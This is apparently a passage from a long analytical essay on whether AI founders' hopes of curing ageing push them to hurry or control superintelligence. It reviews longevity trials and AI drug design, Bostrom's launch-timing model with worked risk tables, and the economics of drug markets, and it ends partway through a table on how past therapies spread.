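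Critics such as the science writer Philip Ball attribute the interest in longevity to a fear of death. They may be right about some founders, and Ellison and Thiel have both been openly hostile to death. But people can want to cure disease without being driven by that fear. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it is easy to argue that children should not die of diseases we can prevent, a view hardly anyone would dispute.

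### Do thoughts of death make people want wealth or power?

Terror management theory, from social psychology, is a more general reason to suspect a connection. According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, which people manage by holding on to things that seem valuable or lasting, such as their nation, religion or reputation. Wealth and power might serve the same purpose.

Tim Kasser and Kennon Sheldon tested the idea as it applies to money in *Of Wealth and Death* (2000). They asked some students to write about their own death and others to write about listening to music. In the first experiment, those who had written about death expected to be worth more in 15 years, and to spend more on pleasures such as clothes and entertainment. In the second, students played a game in which they ran companies harvesting timber from a shared forest, and those who had written about death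 tried to harvest more.

Both experiments were small, with only dozens of students. The first measured what students expected to have, which may differ from what they wanted. The forest game comes closer to measuring greed, but taking extra timber in a game is very different from spending years trying to control a technology.

Many Labs 4, a much larger project, later cast doubt on the theory's basic method. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which thinking about death had made American students favour the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of a critical one. Their published analysis covered 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories. They found no such effect, even in the laboratories that used a procedure designed with advice from the theory's original researchers.

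Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, who support the theory, disputed this result because the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its plan required. When they left those laboratories out, they found an effect in the laboratories whose procedure the original researchers had advised on. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules for which laboratories and participants to include, and found that the evidence mostly counted against an effect. The critics' complaint was reasonable, but an effect that appears only when certain data are included or left out is a weak basis for explaining anyone's behaviour.

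Many Labs 4 tested attitudes to a country, so it did not directly refute Kasser and Sheldon's findings about money. Even if those findings are right, they do not fit the argument about AI very well. In terror management theory, people seek wealth and status as substitutes for a longer life because they cannot escape death. A founder who expected AI to cure ageing ought to need those substitutes less.

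## How much could AI lengthen life, and how soon?

Whether a founder has good reason to expect AI to cure ageing depends on the biology. As of December 2026, nobody has shown that any treatment slows or reverses ageing in people. Researchers running the first human trial of cellular reprogramming have reported results from only three patients.

### How cellular reprogramming works

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes. Nerve cells differ from liver cells because they use different genes, and chemical tags attached to the DNA help determine which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags changes over a lifetime, and many researchers think this is one cause of ageing.

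In the mid-2000s the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC, can together return a mature cell to a state much like that of an embryonic stem cell. These "Yamanaka factors" do not alter the genes themselves but remove many of the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A cell that reverts completely loses its specialised identity. This is useful in the laboratory, but inside the body such cells can form tumours.

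Partial reprogramming aims to remove only the signs of age. According to Contrary Research, it takes only a few days of exposure to the reprogramming factors, while full reprogramming takes several weeks. In 2016 Belmonte's team used mice with progeria, a disease that causes premature ageing, in which the factors could be switched on and off with doxycycline, a common antibiotic. Max reports that treated mice lived 30 per cent longer on average than untreated ones.

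Mice that age normally are a better test. Macip and colleagues (2024) treated mice that were already 124 weeks old. The treated mice typically lived about 18 more weeks, compared with 9 for untreated mice. The treatment doubled the time they had left but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7 per cent.

Sinclair's laboratory made the method safer by leaving out c-MYC, the factor most closely tied to cell growth and cancer. In 2020 his team reported that the other three had restored vision in mice. Treating a whole person would be much harder, because the body has about 200 types of cell and a dose that suits one type may harm others nearby. Scientists also don't know how an old cell retains a record of its younger state, and some doubt that the factors caused all the improvements seen in experiments. Yamanaka told Max that ageing also involves damage to the genes and to the tissue around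 cells, so he expects future treatments to combine several approaches.

### The first human trials

Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is running the reprogramming trial. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry the genes for the three factors into one eye. The patient then takes doxycycline for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The registry entry *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* gives a planned enrolment of 18 people aged 40 to 85. Some have glaucoma, and others have sudden damage to the optic nerve caused by poor blood flow.

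In October the company presented its first results, from three people with glaucoma 56 days after the injection, at an ophthalmology conference, as Park reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026). Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* lists no serious side effects, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three patients did better on a standard test of light detection across the field of vision, improving clearly at no less than 28 per cent of the points tested.

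These results are encouraging about safety but are only weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial had no comparison group, everyone knew who was receiving the drug, and scores on this test vary between visits and often improve with practice. Even a real improvement would show only that reprogramming can repair an eye, not that it can lengthen life.

Retro's first trial tests RTR242, a pill that does not involve reprogramming. It is meant to restart autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle damaged material, and Retro hopes to use it against Alzheimer's disease. *Retro Biosciences*, a profile on the longevity site Lifespan.io, describes a first stage with five groups of eight healthy volunteers. In each group, six people take a single dose of between 50 and 800 milligrams and two take a placebo. Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* reports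 that the trial is randomised and double-blind and takes place in Adelaide, Australia.

Retro gave RTR242 to the first eight people in December 2025 and planned to publish results in the third quarter of 2026. It appears not to have published any by early December 2026, though a short delay would not be unusual. The results will mainly concern safety and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. They cannot show whether RTR242 helps people with Alzheimer's, let alone whether it adds the ten healthy years Retro is aiming for.

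Other companies are further behind. NewLimit plans to begin testing a reprogramming treatment for the liver in 2027, and Retro's work on reprogramming tissue inside the body has not reached patients. Calico is older than any of them, but its first drug, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in January 2025, more than eleven years after Google founded the company.

### What AI has added

AI's clearest contribution to reprogramming came from OpenAI's work with Retro. The GPT-4b micro model proposed new versions of two Yamanaka factors, SOX2 and KLF4, and Retro's scientists tested them in human cells. The natural factors typically convert fewer than one cell in a thousand into stem cells. In *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), OpenAI reported that over 30 per cent of the SOX2 designs outperformed the natural protein, although they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average.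 The best combinations of new proteins raised the levels of certain stem-cell markers more than 50-fold.

This was a large improvement in a difficult laboratory task. But the markers show that a cell is on its way to becoming a stem cell, which is what Retro wants when it grows replacement cells outside the body. A treatment inside the body has to stop well before that point, so pushing cells more strongly toward becoming stem cells could make the treatment more dangerous.

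General-purpose AI models can now design proteins too. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs had shown signs of binding to all five targets tested. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News. That rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once and needs only a few good ones. But binding is an early step, and most molecules that bind to a target never become medicines.

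AI has also helped researchers search for drugs and analyze experiments. Sinclair told Max that his laboratory had used it to sort through about eight billion compounds, and researchers at Altos are training it to judge which treatments best repair stressed skin cells.

Of the drugs that developers credit to AI, the furthest along is Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two late-stage studies, more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks (Reuters, *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies*). Takeda's application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is based on data from nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). A decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).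 How much credit AI deserves is debatable, because the drug's discovery also relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

Rentosertib is a clearer case of AI design and is more closely connected with ageing. Software from Insilico Medicine identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people and usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group's average fell by 20 millilitres. Each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that it was starting a trial of 320 patients, each treated for a year.

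### Why therapies arrive more slowly than discoveries

Insilico Medicine says it takes 12 to 18 months to find a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. That would save one to three years of a process that usually takes more than ten. Even if AI eliminated the discovery stage, most of the wait would remain. AI could do more by picking better candidates, since over 90 per cent of new drugs fail, but a company still has to test each candidate in people to find out whether it was a good choice.

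Regulators also do not recognise ageing as a disease and have no agreed way to measure whether a drug slows it, so companies test their treatments on particular conditions, such as glaucoma or Alzheimer's. Researchers have proposed a trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) that would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record how soon they develop any of several age-related diseases. Metformin is cheap and doctors have prescribed it for decades, yet as of May 2026 the researchers were still trying to fund the trial.

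Testing whether a drug makes people live longer takes even more volunteers. Suppose that 70-year-olds have a 2 per cent chance of dying within a year, and that this risk rises by a tenth with each year of age. If a drug cut their death rate by a tenth, a five-year trial would need about 25,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug halved their death rate, about 700 would be enough. Researchers could therefore confirm a dramatic benefit fairly quickly, but only for the years the trial covered. They would have to wait to find out whether the drug could keep someone alive to 150 or cause cancer 20 years later.

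Ageing clocks might shorten the wait. These statistical models estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as blood proteins. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reported that six clocks gave younger readings in the lung trial. But a sick person whose lungs improve may look younger on a clock even if the drug has done nothing to ageing itself. Insilico Medicine acknowledges that its laboratory findings do not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing therapy. Before regulators could rely on a clock, someone would have to show that drugs which improve its readings also help people live longer, and that requires the kind of long trial the clock is meant to replace.

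### Could AI fit a century of biology into a decade?

Amodei considered many of these obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that much progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that the same scientists often make several of them. He took this as evidence that talent is scarce and that millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He did not think AI could fit a century of progress into a year, because experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

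He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect any effect. The figures of 25,000 and 700 volunteers support this. He also cited the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year. But those trials were fast partly because many thousands of volunteers were exposed to the virus within months. Ageing causes damage over decades, so a healthy 50-year-old who took an anti-ageing drug might show no obvious benefit for many years.

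His case for faster discovery is stronger than his case for a lifespan of 150. The doubling he extrapolates from added about 35 years to life expectancy, but a second doubling would have to add about 75. Another 35 years would bring life expectancy only to about 110. Much of the earlier gain came from preventing child deaths, which are now rare in rich countries.

Demographers see little sign of a second doubling of life expectancy. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990, and concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. They defined radical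 life extension as a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade, less than a third of what escape velocity would require.

Part of the reason is that the risk of death climbs steeply with age. If it rises by 10 per cent a year, halving it at every age gives each person the risk of someone about seven years younger, which adds only about seven years of life. Adding 70 years this way would require cutting the risk at every age nearly 800-fold. Curing one disease after another, as medicine has mostly done, therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

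A treatment that slowed ageing would change this calculation. If the risk of death rose by about 5 per cent with each year of age instead of 10, starting from birth, people would typically live to nearly 150. Past trends can't rule this out, because no past medicine slowed ageing. Olshansky and colleagues allow for this, calling radical life extension implausible *unless* medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. But if past trends are a poor guide to a new kind of medicine, they can't support Amodei's prediction of a second doubling either. Both positions depend on whether a treatment can slow or reverse ageing in people, and trials so far have not shown that one can.

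People in the field forecast slower progress than Amodei does. Sinclair, who is known for bold claims, told Max he hoped that widely available medicines would reverse some aspects of ageing within 20 years. Belmonte's guess of 30 years deserves some weight, because in 2016 he correctly predicted that a human trial of reprogramming was about ten years away. Progress could still be much faster if AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects. For now, a treatment for one or two diseases of old age by the mid-2030s looks plausible, but a doubling of the human lifespan by then looks very unlikely.

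### What the wait means at 40, 60 and 80

Altman is 41, Thiel is 59 and Ellison is 82, so the same timetable would affect them very differently. The table uses the same risks of death as the trial example above. Its last two columns show how much a drug would add to average remaining life if it halved the pace at which those risks rise with age but did not reverse past ageing.

| Age now | Chance of living 15 more years | Chance of living 30 more years | Gain if the drug arrives today | Gain if it arrives in 15 years |
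|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 82% | 27 years | 14 years |
| 60 | 77% | 26% | 12 years | 3 years |
| 80 | 18% | Less than 0.1% | 3 years | About a month |

These are rough figures for an average person, and a rich founder with good doctors would probably do somewhat better. A 40-year-old will probably still be alive even if Belmonte's guess of 30 years is right, but would miss many years of benefit by waiting. A 60-year-old will probably survive a delay of 15 years but would then gain little from a drug that only slows ageing.

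An 80-year-old would gain little from such a drug even if it were available today. To live much longer, they would need a treatment that reverses ageing throughout the body, which is harder to develop than one that slows it. They would also need it soon. If it arrived in 5 years instead of 15, their chance of living to see it would rise from 18 to about 72 per cent, while a 40-year-old's would rise only from 96 to 99 per cent.

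## Does wanting to live longer give a reason to hurry AI?

Ordinary research may take decades to produce a treatment for ageing, if it ever does. Someone who wants to benefit from one might therefore prefer superintelligence to arrive sooner, even at some risk to everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much risk would be worth taking on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

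### Now or never

Suppose there are only two options, to launch a superintelligence today or never to launch one. On Bostrom's figures, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 after a successful launch, while a failed launch kills everybody at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

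The 97 per cent limit comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If every year counts equally, a small chance of living that long outweighs 40 certain years. Age makes little difference, since the limit is still 96 per cent for someone with 60 years left. The 33 per cent limit is in some ways more surprising, because it means accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in return for 20 more years.

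### How long to wait

A more realistic question is when to launch. Safety research may reduce the risk over time, but some people will die while they wait. Bostrom's timing model weighs these against each other. Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before launch and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*. A person's expected remaining life, if the launch happens after *t* years, is

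E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the life expectancy that follows. E(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀)

Bostrom's appendix expresses the same result as a waiting time, *t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]. If the risk is already below the threshold, the best time to launch is now.

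Suppose someone has 40 years left and a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and *r* is 0.1. Waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. The chance of dying during that year takes only about 1.25 points off the person's chance of a very long life, because the launch would have failed half the time anyway. Waiting remains worthwhile for about nine and a half years. By then the risk of catastrophe is down to 19 per cent, and waiting has raised the person's overall chance of a very long life from 50 to 64 per cent.

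Someone with 10 years left has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year. Waiting a year lowers their chance of a very long life by about 5 percentage points because they may die first, and raises it by about 5 because the risk from AI falls. They should therefore wait less than a month and launch while that risk is still almost 50 per cent. If the world waited nine and a half years instead, their chance of a very long life would fall to 31 per cent.

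The best wait before launch also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and it is longest when progress is moderate. Bostrom found that with a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by just 1 per cent a year, since people would die waiting for very little extra safety. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent a year, because the work is soon done.

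### Adding realistic death rates

The model makes the serious simplification that the risk of dying is constant until the launch. For someone with 40 years left, this implies a 31 per cent chance of dying within 15 years, but a typical 40-year-old's chance is about 4 per cent. The assumed risk is also too high for the world as a whole. The model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.75 per cent of the population a year.

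The same reasoning works if the hazard rises with age. The table uses a starting risk of 50 per cent, an *r* of 0.1 and the death rates from the earlier calculations on drug trials. In the last column, a treatment arrives 15 years after a successful launch.

| Age now | Average years left | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait if treatment takes 15 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 20 years | 7% | 13 years |
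| 60 | 23 | 11 years | 17% | 4 years |
| 80 | 9 | 2.5 years | 39% | None |

A 40-year-old who cared only about living as long as possible would therefore have good reason to be patient. Slow clinical trials would give people of every age more reason to hurry, because they would have to survive the trials as well as the wait for the launch.

Health, wealth and happiness matter as well as age. Bostrom argues that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose. A founder who is a healthy billionaire has a great deal to lose, and so has a reason to be more cautious than most people of the same age.

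### Discounting, risk aversion and other cures

Many people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The now-or-never limit then falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and the 9.4-year wait grows to 11.3 years. Bostrom also considers the case where life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes people more impatient and shortens the wait to 6.7 years.

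Risk aversion lengthens the wait again, from 6.7 years to 8.4. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life rise less than in proportion to its length, at a rate taken from health economics research. Someone with these preferences would want about a 60 per cent chance of success before staking their remaining life on doubling it.

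Nobody knows whether people's preferences about decades of life carry over to centuries. A person who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would refuse any now-or-never risk above 50 per cent. For Altman, who says he does not want to live forever, the relevant gain may be closer to 20 years than to 1,360. In the constant-hazard model, someone with 40 years left who could gain only 20 more should wait about 20 years, until the risk had fallen to 7 per cent.

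A rejuvenation therapy found without superintelligence would also reduce the hurry. If ordinary medicine doubled a person's remaining life from 40 to 80 years, their best wait for superintelligence would grow from nine and a half years to almost 16. Bostrom notes that being confident the therapy was coming would be enough, even before it arrived. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

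The effect is smaller in his more detailed models, partly because he assumes that safety research advances fastest soon after researchers have a working system to study. For the same reason, he often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. But he does not estimate how likely it is that a therapy will arrive without superintelligence. This is a large gap, because someone who expects such a therapy has much less reason to gamble.

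### More years or more money?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked a similar question about society as a whole. He imagined a planner choosing whether to use an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. He calculated the highest risk worth taking for that AI and for one that also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

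| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Highest risk for faster growth alone | Highest risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| More quickly (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the first row, even unlimited consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Longer life is different because extinction risk and lower mortality both change how likely people are to be alive, so they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

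This supports the idea that a billionaire with little reason to take risks for more money might still take them for more years of life. Jones has also suggested that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford. He did not measure anyone's attitude to risk.

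Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious than Jones. They asked how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth, and found that it would be worth paying a great deal to reduce even a small risk. If nobody could remove the risk entirely, the planner might prefer not to build the AI. The economic case for hurrying is therefore much weaker if AI doesn't lengthen lives.

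### Is it right to take the gamble?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks it reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before anyone takes such a risk with their lives. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but many people would probably refuse a risk far below 97 per cent.

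Launching AI would expose people to a new danger that somebody else had chosen. Nobody consents to dying of old age either, but people already face that danger, and a delay would leave it in place.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why this matters. A purely selfish person who is going to die has no reason to care whether everyone else dies too, because their own life is equally short either way. Someone who cares about their descendants does have a reason, because those descendants can outlive them only if humanity survives.

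Caring about future people can favour taking a risk with AI if the only alternative is never to use it. In that case, Jones found that a planner who gave the distant future much more weight might accept a risk of extinction of over 90 per cent if AI halved the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. If the alternative is instead to wait 20 years for a safer launch, later generations lose almost nothing by the delay and are more likely to exist at all.

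*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of faster AI development, replies that nobody can predict effects over such long periods, so policy should focus on people alive today. It supports a one-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cuts it by one. Bostrom's model gives the same answer in both cases. People who want their grandchildren to live would find little comfort in the essay's other argument, that if AI destroyed humanity, an AI civilisation might survive and spread through space.

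Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would then approve of killing 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Most people would find that horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think a 97 per cent chance of extinction, which the model treats as equivalent, is worse, because killing 97 per cent of people would leave survivors who could have children.

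Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. These are fair points, but they also count against using life expectancy alone to decide when to launch.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns at the start of an online version that it leaves out other important factors. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers draw. He worries that the paper will encourage AI leaders such as Amodei to press ahead. Bostrom's disclaimers are clear, but he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe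 probabilities are often worth accepting", and someone reading quickly could easily take that as advice.

The moral objections do much less to remove the selfish reason for haste. Someone who cares only about their own survival faces the same odds whether or not others have consented, and whether or not humanity has a future without them. Most people care about more than their own survival, so an 80-year-old with grandchildren may well prefer a later launch than the table suggests.

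### Would progress on ageing reduce the hurry?

In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) argues that people tolerate more risk from AI because they see no other hope of escaping old age. He has often heard people say that superintelligence might kill them but ageing certainly will. He thinks some of the pressure to rush AI would disappear if researchers could show that existing methods work against ageing.

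Wood proposes to start with mice. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation plans to give eight treatments, in various combinations, to ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months. It aims to at least double their remaining lifespan. In an earlier experiment with four treatments, the benefits of each added together, but the total fell well short of this goal. Wood believes that even a partial success would help to show that ageing can be treated without superintelligence.

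Bostrom's model supports the proposal's reasoning, since people who expect to live longer anyway can wait longer for AI. Wood imagines that by 2040 treatments might make older people biologically at least ten years younger. If such a treatment gave a 60-year-old today the death rates of a 50-year-old, their best wait would grow from 11 years to about 15. A result in mice would justify much less extra waiting, because it might not carry over to people and an 80-year-old could not wait long enough to find out.

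Wood runs the foundation part-time and ends by asking for donations, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He has no measurements showing that fear of ageing makes AI developers hurry, and he accepts that profit, international rivalry and prestige play a part. Still, the research would be worth doing even if he were wrong about its effect on AI. He proposes it in addition to safety work and regulation.

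### From haste to control

A person who wants superintelligence soon has a reason to influence when it is launched. They might start an AI company, raise money for it or oppose rules that would slow its work. This influence is one kind of control over AI, and a chief executive has more of it than an ordinary investor.

Hurrying AI may do little to help someone live longer. Bostrom notes that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. An 80-year-old who brought the launch forward by six months would raise their chance of living to see it by two or three percentage points. They would also face a higher risk of catastrophe if developers would otherwise have spent those months making the system safer.

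Wanting to live longer can also be a reason to slow down. A 40-year-old founder who thought the risk was 50 per cent would want to wait, and leading the field would help them do that. Bostrom describes how a developer could use its lead to take extra precautions without being overtaken. The wish for a longer life could therefore make both hasty and cautious founders want to run the leading company.

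The danger is greater when the person in charge wants to launch and others do not. In the table, an 80-year-old would launch at a risk of 39 per cent, while a 40-year-old would wait until the risk fell to 7 per cent. An elderly leader might then be tempted to mislead the board or evade a regulator, imposing a risk of death on people who had refused it. But the leader would have no reason yet to keep the treatment from anyone, because in Bostrom's model withholding it from others does not lengthen a person's own life.

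## Would ordinary markets give founders the same therapies?

Even the very rich cannot buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because none exists. Greenfield reported that Joe Betts-LaCroix, Retro's chief executive, said someone like Joe Biden or Elon Musk could write "as big a check as you want" and still nobody would know how to cure it.

If the only obstacle to living longer is that no treatment exists yet, a founder mainly needs somebody to discover one. Once a company sells it, a billionaire can afford it, and it hardly matters whose AI helped to find it. This holds only if the company is willing to sell and the buyer can lawfully take the treatment. Either condition could fail, but both have been met for most medicines so far.

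### Why a billionaire gains from a large market

Knowledge of how to treat ageing would be non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. If biologists learned which genes to switch on and for how long, treating a million people would not weaken the effect on the first. Someone would still have to make the doses, though a pill would probably be cheap to copy. Retro also hopes to replace an old person's blood stem cells with new ones, and that kind of treatment could stay expensive if technicians had to grow cells for each patient.

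Research costs the same however many people use the result. If a programme to treat ageing cost $100 billion, 100 billionaires who kept the treatment to themselves would each pay $1 billion, whereas 100 million patients sharing the cost would each pay $1,000. The billionaires would also be hard to organise, since each would prefer the other 99 to pay. Patents avoid this problem by letting a company recover its costs from patients later, which makes investors willing to fund the research.

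Large markets also attract more research. Sales figures alone can't prove this, because a good new drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, therefore studied changes in demand that came from the ageing of the American baby boomers rather than from drug research. They measured how much people of each age used each category of drug. Then they calculated how ageing would have changed the market for each category if those habits had stayed the same, and compared the results with the new drugs that the FDA approved.

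As the baby boomers reached middle age, companies introduced fewer new drugs for the young and more for the middle-aged. A 1 per cent increase in potential market size was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient never sold before in the United States, the increase was 4 to 6 per cent.

These effects look implausibly large, partly because of how Acemoglu and Linn defined the market. They found that when the potential market grew by 1 per cent, the actual market grew by about 4 per cent, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in line with the actual market. They also noted that the extra drugs might be less useful than average.

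Economists agree that bigger markets bring more new drugs, but later estimates of how many more vary widely. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that a market 1 per cent larger brought only 0.23 per cent more new drugs, so doubling the market would add about 17 per cent. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a study of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, that put the increase from a 1 per cent larger market at about 2.8 per cent.

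Even the lowest of these estimates favours a mass market. Dubois and colleagues calculated that it takes $2.5 billion of extra revenue, on average, to support the invention of one new drug. A hundred billionaires paying $10 million each would bring in $1 billion, less than half of that, while a hundred million patients paying $1,000 each would bring in $100 billion, enough for 40 drugs. A treatment for ageing might cost far more to develop than an average drug, which would make it even harder for a small group of buyers to fund.

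Governments might also be large customers. At a May 2026 conference, recorded in the Milken Institute's *Breakthroughs Reshaping Aging and Longevity* (2026), the biotechnology executive Carina Kern said that kidney disease alone accounts for 24 per cent of Medicare's budget. A treatment that prevented several diseases of old age could save some of that money, giving a public insurer a reason to offer it widely.

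However, the savings might not cover the price. Miller (2026), in *GLP-1s save on health costs if they don't go above this price*, reports that the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health found that people taking GLP-1 drugs had fewer hospital stays and lower health costs, but the savings didn't cover the drugs' current price. People who live longer also draw their pensions for longer.

### Letting other people go first

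The first people to take a new drug run risks that nobody has measured. Suppose a drug kills one user in 1,000. A trial that gave it to 30 people, the number due to receive RTR242 in Retro's first trial, would have about a 3 per cent chance of revealing even one such death. With 3,000 people, the chance would be 95 per cent. Some harms also take years to appear. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew it in 2004.

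A billionaire who hopes to live for centuries has more to lose than most people from a treatment that turns out to cause cancer. They should want many others to take it first, ideally in large trials with careful records. Paying more would not get them the same information, because it comes only from watching many people for a long time.

Bryan Johnson's experience illustrates the risk of taking a longevity drug before it is proven. He took rapamycin, a transplant drug that lengthens the lives of mice, for almost five years and stopped in 2024 because he decided the side effects outweighed any benefit. He had to judge this largely from tests on himself, which are a poor guide to a drug's lifetime effects.

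An 80-year-old may reasonably accept a risk that a 40-year-old would refuse, because they might die before better evidence is available. But an old person can often volunteer for a trial without owning the company that runs it. For example, the trial of ER-100, the reprogramming treatment for the eye, accepts patients up to age 85.

### More companies, more attempts

Competition also makes it more likely that at least one therapy will work. If each drug candidate has a one-in-ten chance of success, 20 independent candidates have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A founder can buy a successful drug whichever company makes it. Google waited more than eleven years for Calico's first drug, which failed, but Larry Page could still buy a treatment from NewLimit if NewLimit developed one.

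The attempts are not really independent, because Altos, NewLimit, Retro and Life Biosciences all work on cellular reprogramming, and an unexpected danger in the method could cause several of them to fail. But they are targeting different organs and testing different combinations of genes, and other companies are pursuing drugs that don't involve reprogramming.

Competition between AI developers increases the number of attempts to find a treatment, because a drug company that cannot get a model from one developer can usually go to another. Someone who kept the best AI from everyone else would reduce the number of teams searching, and would need to be confident that their own team could make up for all the others.

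### How real therapies have spread

At the May conference, Betts-LaCroix described a "biotech social contract" in which new medicines start out expensive and sell mainly in rich countries, then costs fall and patents expire, until a pharmacy in Nigeria can sell a life-saving antibiotic for 18 cents. He has an interest in this account, since his company will want to charge high prices at first. The table compares his account with the history of four kinds of treatment.

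| Treatment | Early price | Later price | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination therapy | $10,000 to $15,000 a year in 1996 | Under $45 a year in poorer countries by 2023 | Half of people with HIV after about 20 years, three-quarters after 28 |
| Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C | $84,000 a course in 2013 | About $60 a course in poorer countries by 2023, including a second drug | About a fifth of infected people after nine years |
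| Wegovy, a GLP-1 drug for weight loss | $1,349 a month in 2021 | $199 to $350 a month in the United States in 2026; generics from $14 in India | About one in eight US adults were taking some GLP-1 drug by late 2025 |
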